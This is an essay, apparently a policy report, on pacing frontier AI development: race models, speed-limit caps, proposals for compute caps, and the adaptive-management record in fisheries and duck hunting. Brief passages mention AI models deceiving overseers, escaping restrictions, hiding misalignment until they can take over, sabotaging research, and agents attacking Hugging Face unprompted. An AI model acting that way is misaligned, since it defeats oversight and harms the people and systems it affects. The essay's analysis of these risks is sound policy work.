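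Nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, but researchers could measure substitutes. They could hold one model fixed and record how much a given amount of work reduces how often the model deceives its overseers or escapes its restrictions in tests. To measure transfer, they could apply the same safety method unchanged to the next model and see how much of the improvement remains. A company could estimate the balance between state and step hazard by comparing the number of serious incidents per month while a model is in service with the number of new kinds of failure that appear when the company introduces a stronger model. These measurements would all miss a system that behaves well until it is capable of taking over, and a mistaken estimate would do the most damage in that case.

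## Will anyone stop if the evidence turns bad?

A year spent studying a dangerous AI system is largely wasted if its developer then releases it on the planned date anyway. In the earlier example of a risky technology, a trial lost about half its value if the company acted on only half of the bad results. Developers have two strong reasons to carry on after a bad result. They collect much of the profit from a powerful system while other people bear most of the harm, and they expect a rival to build the same system if they don't.

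### A company that bears only part of the harm

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere executive in that position has a lot to lose from a bad test result.

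In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what a government should do about such a company when the company may know more than the government does. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and people learn which both by doing and by waiting. The company can always scale up but can never scale down. It also takes the harm less seriously than society does, or expects an outsized share of the gains.

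They recommend a cap on how far the company may have scaled up by each date. The government sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows at the time, and revises it as evidence comes in.

Suppose a company has a technology that will last two years and is good with probability 0.6. In limited use, it yields society 10 a year if it is good and −10 if it is bad. In full use, it yields 30 or −60. A year of limited use reveals whether the technology is good, while waiting a year doesn't. Going straight to full use loses 6 a year on average, or 12 in total. Starting with limited use gains 2 on average in the first year. In the second year, the company expands to full use if the technology is good, which adds 0.6 × 30 = 18 to the average, and continues limited use if it is bad, which subtracts 0.4 × 10 = 4, for an average total of 16 over the two years.

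For a company that keeps all the gains but bears only a quarter of the harm, immediate full use is worth 24 and a limited start is worth 22, so the company goes straight to full use. It would choose the limited start on its own if it bore more than 30% of the harm. A cap that allows only limited use in the first year, and full use only after good news, keeps the company on the path that is better for society.

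Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no policy has a better worst case than this kind of cap, whatever the company secretly knows and however little weight it gives the harm. No policy can guarantee more than 16 in the example, because the company might know no more than the government, in which case the government can't do better than choosing the path itself. The hard part of the proof is showing that the cap never does worse. A company that goes up to the cap does what the government would have done. If it stops short, it probably has bad news of its own or wants to keep its options open. Any reason strong enough to hold back a company that underweights the harm is an even stronger reason for society. If the company secretly knew from the start which kind of technology it had, it would never launch a bad one, and society would get 24 on average.

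Their second theorem is about whether a government would stick to the policy. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the government never has a reason to replace later. A government that promised to forbid full use forever would want to break the promise after a good first year, when full use is worth 30 and limited use 10. A company that foresaw this wouldn't believe the promise. The adaptive cap only requires the government to do what it thinks best at each date, which is an advantage for legislatures that can't bind their successors.

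These results assume a government that wants what is best for the public, understands the evidence and can enforce its limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo say they leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also assume that a company that knew its technology was bad for society wouldn't want it either. That is plausible for a catastrophe that would kill the company's own staff, but less so for a product that makes money by hurting other people.

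The cap is still the best policy in an extension of the model where people can also use the time to make a bad technology good, and where this gets harder the further the company has scaled up. A government then has two reasons to hold the technology at a low level for a while, because doing so gives time both to learn and to prepare.

### Does learning need time or use?

In the example, people could learn only by using the technology. If a year of waiting had also revealed the truth, waiting would have been worth 18, more than the 16 from a limited start, because society would never have been stuck with a bad technology in limited use. Economists who disagree about whether people can learn by waiting can give opposite advice about AI.

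Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the dangers over time. The best policy is then to adopt the technology gradually and speed up as people become more confident that it is safe. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers regulators who discover harms by watching people use AI. Slow adoption delays that discovery, so faster adoption is generally better, especially if people can withdraw the technology afterwards. In the example, starting early is also better if society can abandon a bad technology after the first year. A limited start would then be worth 20, more than waiting would be worth even if it provided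 free information.

People learn about AI in both ways, so it matters which dangers researchers can study in the models they already have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers can now learn a great deal while capabilities stand still, which weakens Gans's argument for hurrying. The argument still applies to dangers that no existing model can exhibit.

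Koh and Sanguanmoo also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, since more powerful systems have done no significant harm and have taught people a lot. The lack of harm so far is weaker evidence than it looks, because risky decisions sometimes turn out well by luck.

### When a disaster strikes everyone

The cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model applies to a single company. With a rival, a developer may have no reason to wait even if it expects to suffer the full harm of a disaster itself. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why with a model of two countries racing to deploy AGI.

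Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *π* the chance that an AGI deployed now is safe, *D* the loss that a disaster would inflict on each country, and *I* the investment needed to deploy. The country that comes second gets a share *S* of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The two countries can expect

lead = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follow = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

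lead − follow = (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*.

The size of the disaster, *D*, does not affect the advantage of leading over following. Suppose that *S* is 0, *π* is 0.5, *V* is 100, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200. The leader expects −60 and the follower −100. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers leading to following by 40. If the disaster is ten times worse, they expect −960 and −1,000, and the difference is still 40.

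Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, a country would rather lead than follow once the prize is above 20, but it expects a net gain from deploying only if the prize is above 220. Raising *D* to 2,000 moves the upper figure to 2,020 and leaves the lower one at 20. So greater danger deters no one and widens the range in which countries race towards an expected loss. When *D* is 200, a planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until the prize was above 420.

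Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't either. The disaster appears on only one side of the comparison, so it doesn't cancel out, and more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

The incentive to race is stronger still for a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it believes its own AGI would be safe with probability *π*₁ and the rival's with probability *π*₂, its advantage from leading (with *S* at 0) is

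*π*₁*V* − *I* + (*π*₁ − *π*₂)*D*.

At 0.6 and 0.5, leading is better by 70 if *D* is 200 and by 250 if *D* is 2,000, so the developers most worried about catastrophe may be the most eager to lead. Tan thinks this describes the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has justified building advanced AI partly by citing the dangers of leaving it to others.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious disaster short of extinction, won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. It may convince everyone that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* has cancelled out, so a larger value doesn't change the decision to race. Among developers who think they are more careful than their rivals, a warning shot would speed up the race.

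However, a warning shot can also change people's estimates of *π*. If an accident in the example convinced both countries that an AGI deployed now had only a 5% chance of being safe, leading would be worth 5 less than following, and neither would want to go first. Evidence that a system will probably fail can therefore deter developers even when evidence about the severity of failure can't. This effect is small if the prize is very large. With a prize of 10,000, the chance of safety would have to fall below 0.1% before either country held back.

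Safety research also narrows the suicide region without anyone having to stop. If it raises *π* from 0.5 to 0.9 while *D* stays at 200, the region shrinks from prizes between 20 and 220 to those between about 11 and 33. This is a good reason to value preparation time in a race, because work finished in advance helps even if nobody slows down later.

### What if the rival might wait too?

The danger cancels because Tan assumes that if one country holds back, the other deploys an equally unsafe system anyway. Suppose instead that the rival does so only with probability *c*, and that otherwise nobody deploys, which is worth 0 to both. With *S* at 0, the advantage of deploying over waiting becomes

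*πV* − *I* − (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

The danger now matters in proportion to the chance that the rival holds back. In the example, a country should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to deploy too. If the disaster is ten times worse, the threshold rises to 96%. So greater danger does deter a country that thinks its rival might hold back.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the RAND Corporation, similarly finds that both sides can stably cooperate when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In the example above, a country that breaks a mutual pause expects −60 instead of 0, so it has no reason to do so. But racing is also stable if each side expects the other to race. Tan answers that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas his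 starts with the race under way, so each side assumes the other will accelerate.

Which model is closer to reality probably depends on how well rivals can watch each other. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would help early on, because a leader that sees its rival is far from deploying can concentrate on safety. Near the end, monitoring could make things worse, because the country in second place may rush out an unsafe system of its own if it learns that the leader is about to deploy. If the prize in the example is above 220, a country does better by breaking the pause even when its rival is certain to keep to it, so an agreement would need penalties as well as monitoring.

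### Penalties and shared prizes

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a penalty that falls only on the developer who deploys an unsafe system, so it doesn't cancel out. A penalty of 2*D*, the combined loss of both countries, makes the leader wait exactly as long as the planner would. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller penalties still help. In the example, 2*D* is 400, but any penalty above 80 makes following better than leading.

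No court would survive an extinction to collect the money, so the developer would have to deposit it in advance and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. This is sensible, but it differs slightly from Tan's algebra, in which the developer loses the money only if the system turns out to be unsafe. The two rules have the same effect only if certifiers rarely make mistakes.

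Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, leading and following are equally good if the follower gets 40% of the prize, and waiting is better if the follower gets more. With an equal split, no prize is large enough to justify racing. Companies could promise to share through a "windfall clause", which commits them to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. But it is hard to see how a country could credibly promise to share a military advantage, which is the prize governments worry about most.

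### Developers ask for limits

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, emphasises that the signatories are asking for preparations to slow down and aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

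The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, much as Tan's model predicts. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development. We should be somewhat cautious about this claim of pressure when companies make it, because it also excuses them from acting first. Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own, so the pressure evidently does not prevent every unilateral delay.

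Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter plays down the chance that AI destroys civilisation, and that "security measures" and "oversight" would be of little use against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the letter's vagueness was worth it, since a blunter one would have had fewer signatures. But the vagueness becomes a problem when somebody has to draft a law. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes the idea of choosing how fast AI develops but says no one knows what it means in practice. He fears policymakers in a hurry will adopt a flawed version. Noahpinion argues that slowing down could delay cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour, so it makes sense only if AI is close to automating its own research and this is dangerous.

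Amodei's September essay accepts both of those claims. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation. He was also alarmed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. The race continues, but this warning shot helped persuade the head of a leading company to ask for rules that would bind his rivals as well as himself, which is the only way Tan expects a warning shot to work.

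The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to do this on its own. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

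Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns this into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. One limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every regulation. Such liability would serve some of the purpose of Tan's penalty, but only for disasters after which someone is still able to sue.

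Mowshowitz is less impressed by Anthropic's "race to the top", the strategy of leading the industry so that competitors copy its safety practices. To lead, Anthropic has to build more capable models, which leads competitors to build more capable models as well.

### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four options in August 2026.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training.

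A gentler version might require a company to use at least 70% of its computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything they do with the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors got free. Outside auditors would check the shares, and companies would have to agree not to train on their customers' data.

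The government could instead limit which models may do AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This limit would slow development most if AI rapidly improves itself, so people who doubt that will happen have little reason to object. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

The last option is a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would require companies to keep it below a threshold such as 1% a month. Companies could advance quickly when it was safe and would have a reason to prefer safer methods. But the limit would depend on the judgment of people the companies would constantly try to influence.

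In August the AI Futures Project considered a risk limit the best option if governments could run it well. It objected to fixed shares of computing power mainly because they add most of the extra time early, when AI is still fairly weak. It argued that an extra month is more useful late in development, because going too fast is more dangerous by then and researchers have smarter AI to help them. In Gan's main scenario, a late pause is clearly better only if research becomes more productive as AI improves and early findings go out of date.

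By November, members of the AI Futures Project had turned against using case-by-case safety judgments for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the assessments would be confusing and controversial, and companies under pressure would probably get dangerous models approved anyway. Westover also considers it unwise to wait until the danger is near before slowing down, because the measures may take longer to work than anyone expects.

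A risk limit works only if assessors recognise the danger, say so and get their way against a company with billions of dollars at stake. A limit on computing power slows development whatever the test results, so nobody has to win an argument about a particular model, but it also slows development when there is no danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems favour a limit that changes with the evidence, but they assume a government that can resist pressure from such companies.

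Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping capability research at a fixed share of each company's computing power. In their example of what a company might disclose, that research takes up 64%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The waiting period in Amodei's outline would cause a shorter delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about 2 months and top-expert-dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months.

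On those figures, the waiting period adds time before AI takes over research completely and lengthens the period afterwards by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. It therefore avoids the trade-off between time to prepare and time to react that makes other policies hard to judge. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a waiting period with a compute cap, because the cap slows progress immediately and the waiting period helps more in the long run.

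All these limits require somebody to know what companies do with their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. He therefore wants companies to start reporting how they use their computing power, and auditors to check the reports, before anyone agrees on the limits.

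### Is it enough to slow one country?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is 4 to 8 months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models and methods. This weakens the usual objection to slowing American companies, which is that China would overtake them. While the lead lasts, the US is in the position of Tan's leader whose rival can't yet deploy, and it could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. American companies are also so poorly protected against foreign spies that racing ahead might just let China steal their best systems. Slowing down while improving security could even increase the American lead at the most dangerous stage.

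In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks that measuring the American lead in months understates it. The US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and as AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly takes the place of researchers. Parrack considers several threats to this advantage, including that China might pool its chips while American companies can't, or that export controls on chips might fail. The danger Tan describes near the end of a race also applies, since a country that has paused until its lead is nearly gone may be unwilling to wait for test results when it starts again.

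An international agreement could last for years, or even decades, but it needs a second government's consent and stricter checks. The AI Futures Project warns that it could leave a large stock of computing power that nobody is using to improve AI. If the agreement then collapsed, takeoff could be very fast. This overhang argument has more force against an international agreement than against a short domestic pause.

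The Toda Peace Institute doubts that an agreement among democracies would be enough for risks as large as those Amodei describes. It calls for a United Nations process on how to verify limits, and for a body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei believes that one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, and that the US has time for reasonable precautions while it stays ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

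The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow development sharply by the time AI can replace a company's programmers, but its members disagree about whether to start now. By the time everyone agreed that AI had reached that point, developers might already have passed more dangerous milestones. The group therefore recommends trying moderate limits now, starting with a requirement that companies use 5% to 20% of their computing power for safety research and publish the results.

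## How often has managing by experiment worked?

Trying a moderate limit on AI development and revising it later would be a form of adaptive management, which means treating each policy as an experiment and changing it in response to the results. Ecologists have recommended this approach for fisheries, rivers and wildlife since the 1970s, but its record is poor, mainly because most programmes never got as far as running an experiment.

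### How the method works

C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management in the mid-1970s, partly out of frustration with attempts to predict ecosystems by modelling them (Rist, Campbell and Frost, 2013, *Adaptive management: where are we now?*). Holling's 1978 book *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* became the standard starting point. In *Adaptive management of renewable resources* (1986), Walters concluded that "actively adaptive, probing, deliberately experimental policies" should be a basic part of managing resources such as fish and forests.

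The work goes in a cycle. Managers agree on their goals and list the policies they could choose. Scientists write down rival models of how the ecosystem works and use each one to predict the effects of each policy. The managers then pick a policy whose predicted effects differ between models, monitor what happens, put more trust in the models that predicted well, and revise the policy.

Suppose one model implies that a river already produces as many salmon as it can, while another implies that it would produce far more if fishing boats let more adults through to spawn. Managers think the two are equally likely. If the boats keep catching the usual number, both models predict the usual returns, so the results can't show which is right. Now suppose the managers halve the catch, and the second model gives an 80% chance of an unusually large return while the first gives 20%. One large return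 would raise the managers' confidence in the second model from 50% to 80%, and two in a row would raise it to 94%.

If the young fish take four years to come back, the first result arrives in year four and the second in year five. But returns also depend on the weather and the sea. If these make the chances 60% and 40% instead, managers need seven large returns in a row to become as confident. That takes at least ten years and is unlikely even if the second model is right.

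Halving the catch is active adaptive management, in which managers accept a short-term loss to learn more. In the passive form, they follow their best current model and correct it as data come in. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, don't think the active form is always better. The passive form is cheaper and easier to start, and it makes sense when more knowledge would hardly improve the policy.

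Ordinary records often can't separate one explanation from another. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, gives the example of hatchery salmon in British Columbia, whose survival at sea had fallen since the mid-1970s. Over the same years, hatcheries released more fish and the ocean changed. Supporters of hatcheries blamed the ocean, while others suspected that it could feed only so many salmon. The data fitted both explanations, and another decade of data under the same policy might have done so too. Deliberately varying the number of fish released could have helped distinguish them, but reducing releases would have cost fishers between $10 million and $100 million a year.

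### What the reviews counted

In a 1997 paper, Walters reviewed 25 exercises he had taken part in over 20 years to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Seven led to fairly large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners couldn't find an experiment that seemed practical. The remaining 16 either vanished without a visible product or got stuck endlessly refining their models.

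Ten years later, Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, looked at a much larger group of more than 100 attempts, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Walters judged most of them failures in the sense that they never carried out an experimental programme, and the handful that did had serious problems with monitoring.

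Westgate and colleagues didn't rely on one person's experience. They searched the scientific literature in October 2011 and applied stricter and stricter criteria.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles that discussed adaptive management | 6,962 |
| Those in ecology, fisheries, forestry or conservation | 1,336 |
| Those that strongly emphasised it in the title, abstract or keywords | 316 |
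| Those that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects described in the 61 articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that also compared their results with a model | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of the articles (61 of 1,336) claimed to practise the method. This often-quoted figure isn't a success rate, because many of the other articles were about theory and never tried to manage anything. The share of projects that tested a model against data, 13 of 54 (24%), is a better guide, but it doesn't measure how many changed a policy or helped wildlife. Ten of the 13 lasted ten years or less. None of them was a fishery, although much of the early work on the method was about fisheries.

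Reviews since 2020 haven't found much improvement. *Implementing adaptive management within a fisheries management context* (Edmondson and Fanning, 2022) found few applied examples and identified only 20 papers to review. Fifteen of those papers covered putting a policy into effect, but only 11 covered monitoring it and 11 covered repeating the cycle.

There is even less evidence on whether the method improves results. The Conservation Measures Partnership, a group of conservation organisations that promotes adaptive management, looked for evidence that it makes projects more successful and reported little that was robust and consolidated, although people in the field broadly assume that it works (CMP, 2021). The method may still have an effect, but its supporters had had more than 40 years to demonstrate one.

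### Why most programmes stalled

Lack of money for monitoring is one of the three main causes of failure Walters gave in 2007. Experimenters have to measure many things in many places for years, and an agency that cuts this spending may have no usable results before its next irreversible decision. California law required the state to evaluate its marine protected areas adaptively. Many people helped choose the sites, but Walters observes in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to find out whether any of the areas did any good.

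Spending a lot doesn't guarantee a clear result either. On the Columbia River, dam operators released extra water each spring to help young salmon reach the sea, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Habitats, hatcheries and conditions at sea were changing at the same time, so nobody could isolate the effect of the extra water. Walters pointed out that the operators could have learned more and lost less power by alternating high and normal flows in a planned sequence.

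Even a good experiment may be slow, because populations of fish, birds and mammals seldom respond fully in less than a decade or two. The danger may arrive before the results do. The delay also makes experiments look like bad investments. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of $100 in 20 years is worth only $55 today, and the managers who pay for the experiment will probably have retired by then.

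The fear that an experiment is itself too risky relates to the condition that we must be able to survive getting the signal. Sometimes the fear is justified. To learn whether fishing or the environment drives changes in Pacific halibut numbers, managers would have to allow heavy fishing to continue while the stock declined. But Walters thought most such objections were excuses for delay, since the existing policy is often risky too. On the Hudson River, environmental groups wanted power plants to build cooling towers, which could cost up to $1 billion, because the plants' water intakes killed young fish. The plants could instead have coordinated their refuelling shutdowns so that fish kills rose and fell on a two-year cycle, which would have let scientists look for an effect. That would have cost several million dollars a year, whereas even a 10% chance of having to build $1 billion towers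 has an expected cost of $100 million.

Many programmes also lacked anyone both able and willing to change course. Experiments mostly went ahead where a single agency was in charge and a few dedicated people kept them going. They floundered in places like the Everglades and the upper Mississippi, where several agencies had overlapping powers. Officials also had good personal reasons to wait. A bold decision has immediate drawbacks, while even a short delay may leave the problem to a successor. Johnson and Pine argue in *Governing for Learning* that failure is predictable because agencies tend to promote people who follow procedure and avoid conflict, and rarely reward anyone for admitting that an earlier decision was wrong.

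Disputes about values make it even harder to change course. A popular trout fishery had grown up in the steady, cold flows below Libby Dam, on the Kootenai River, but endangered sturgeon needed the old spring floods back. Walters feared that managers would compromise on a flood big enough to harm the trout but too small to help the sturgeon. People might then wrongly conclude that floods don't help sturgeon.

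The remaining condition is that a signal must bear on the next stage, and a small pilot chosen because it is cheap can fail it. In the 1970s, Walters and Ray Hilborn proposed reducing the catch of sockeye salmon across the whole Fraser River. Government biologists preferred to vary the number of spawning fish at one or a few sites. Walters and Hilborn objected that this would miss the most important effect, that a larger population might spread and recolonise empty streams. Pink salmon in the same river had done this. In the early 1950s people saw a few thousand of them spawning in one upriver tributary, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river.

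*Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023) counted the obstacles mentioned in 65 papers on wildlife. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% concerned the management process itself, such as vague goals, lack of staff or poor communication. Another 14% concerned laws and institutions, and 13% concerned the ecosystem. These percentages measure how often papers mention an obstacle rather than how much damage it does, but they are consistent with Walters's view that the main difficulty is organisational.

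### Is the success rate too harsh?

Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai (2006) observed in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management* that many initiatives promoted as examples of the method seem to lack its essential features. In a typical case described by Johnson and Pine, nobody writes down rival hypotheses or decides in advance what would change if the results were surprising, and years later the programme has "data but no learning". Excluding such programmes would make the method's record look better.

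But this doesn't account for the failures among Walters's 25 cases, where people did plan, but fewer than a third of the plans led to an experiment. We should also count the empty programmes when asking whether to trust a promise to learn, because the public accepts a risk when somebody has promised to watch and adjust, and it can't tell at the outset which promises will be empty.

The published cases may also be unrepresentative, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Researchers rarely publish unfinished projects, which hides failures. *Managing Science/Management Partnerships* (1998), a reply to Walters, welcomed his paper for bringing out problems that many people had met in practice but not published. On the other hand, agencies may describe successful projects only in internal reports. Westgate and colleagues suspect this happens in fisheries in particular. They also found 58 articles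 about projects that were still being set up, some of which may have succeeded later.

Walters's first tally is small but probably the most informative of these counts. He knew about the projects from the planning stage, so his count didn't depend on whether anyone published the results. Its main limitation is that he worked on large, contested rivers and coasts, where experiments are unusually hard to arrange.

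These results call for caution, mainly because the reviews don't compare adaptive management with anything else, so the failures they report don't show that advance planning would have done better. Seven of Walters's stalled cases turned into long programmes of data collection and increasingly detailed modelling, which is a kind of preparation, and he was scathing about them. Several models can fit the same history equally well and still make very different predictions about a new policy. Westgate and colleagues found no alternative that was clearly better.

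Analysis can still narrow the options. On the Kootenai, Walters and Josh Korman used a model to examine three explanations for why young sturgeon had stopped surviving. The decline should have started many years earlier than it did if the loss of backwater habitat had caused it, and several years later if the loss of nutrients had. Only the reduced summer flows fitted the timing. Managers could therefore avoid paying for two remedies that probably wouldn't have brought the sturgeon back, without waiting for an experiment on either.

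Most of the failures were programmes that never ran an experiment, so they are weak evidence of how much people learn from the experiments they do run. Some people learned a lot from their experiments even when the first attempt went badly. In New Zealand, for example, conservationists got useful information from a failed attempt to reintroduce the hihi, an endangered bird.

### What the record can tell us about AI

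Neither 24% nor 28% is a sound forecast for AI. There is only one Everglades, and its birds may take ten years to respond to a change in water levels. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model, change the instructions for half of them, and compare the results the same day. This removes most of the difficulties of experimenting on an ecosystem, and monitoring should be cheaper. But the organisational difficulties remain, because executives and officials who face a bad test result have the same reasons to delay as the managers of a river.

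Faster testing helps little when the response is slow. Suppose it takes one month to test a model and 11 months to change a rule. METR most recently estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, by the time the new rule took effect, the newest models would be able to handle tasks about ten times as long as the tested model could. Cutting the test to a day would shorten the cycle by less than a tenth, while halving the time needed to change the rule would shorten it by almost half.

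Managing by experiment suits some AI decisions much better than others. Johnson and Pine would use it only for decisions that recur, that somebody has the authority to make, and that people can change later as they learn. Releasing a new version of a chatbot meets these requirements, but handing AI research over to systems that humans can no longer control does not, because people would have no later chance to apply what they learned. For an irreversible step, Walters advises looking for a reversible one similar enough to be informative.

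The record is more useful as a reason to discount promises to experiment. Suppose a month of reaction time is worth 4 months of preparation if people use it for experiments that change decisions, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of their doing so were 28%, the share of Walters's plans that led to an experiment of any size, the month would be worth only about 1.1 months of preparation on average. The right figure for AI could be much higher, but people who want to rely on reaction time need to explain why it would be. Preparation should be discounted too, because officials can ignore a plan as easily as a test result.

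One remedy is to agree on the response in advance. The barnacle goose went from threatened to superabundant in three or four decades and is now the most common goose in Europe, but its legal protection still prevents governments from setting a goal to reduce its numbers. Månsson and colleagues suggest writing triggers into the law, such as a population size at which management must change direction. An AI law could similarly specify a test result that automatically stops further training, so that the rule is in place before the danger appears.

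## Why did learning work for duck hunting rules and fail for cod fishing?

Adaptive management has a poor record, but the US government has used a form of it to set duck hunting seasons since 1995 and has completed the full cycle almost every year. The operators of Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona have learned a lot from 30 years of experiments, but other demands on the river often keep them from acting on the results. Off Newfoundland, the Canadian government assessed its most important cod stock every year and still let boats fish it until 1992, when very few fish were left.

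### Ducks: four models and a yearly count

Mallards make up a large share of the ducks that Americans shoot, and biologists have long disagreed about whether hunting reduces their numbers. If hunting deaths are additive, every duck shot in autumn means one fewer in spring. If they are compensatory, hunting up to a certain level doesn't change the number alive in spring, because fewer of the remaining ducks die of other causes. Biologists also disagreed about how much crowding reduces breeding. Combining two answers to each question produced four models, and in 1995 managers gave each a weight of 25%.

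The best hunting season differs from model to model. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002), if hunting deaths are compensatory, the longest season is best however few ducks there are. The most cautious seasons come from the model that combines additive deaths with breeding that hardly depends on crowding, because such a population doesn't breed much faster after it shrinks.

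The Service chooses from a short list of seasons. In 2002, for example, it could give hunters in the Mississippi Flyway, one of four regions based on migration routes, a restrictive season of 30 days with a limit of 3 ducks a day, a moderate season of 45 days with a limit of 6, or a liberal season of 60 days with a limit of 6. It could also set a 20-day season in bad years or cancel hunting altogether.

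Each spring, crews in aircraft count breeding ducks and the ponds they depend on. Hunters report the leg bands of ducks they shoot, and biologists use these reports to estimate the share of the population killed by hunting. A computer program then calculates the best season for every combination of duck numbers, pond numbers and model weights. The best season is the one that gives the largest total harvest over the long run, with a harvest counting for less if it would probably leave fewer than 8.8 million mallards. In 2002 there were 8.53 million mallards in the middle of the continent and 1.44 million ponds in the Canadian prairies, and the program recommended the liberal season.

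### One update, worked through

In spring 1998 crews counted 9.6 million mallards in the main survey area. The weighted average of the four models predicted a fall to 8.1 million by the next spring, but the number rose to 10.8 million, about two standard errors above the prediction.

Managers update the weights with Bayes' theorem. Each model gives a range of likely counts, and its fit is the probability it gave to the count that crews actually obtained. The new weight is

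old weight × fit ÷ (sum of old weight × fit over all four models).

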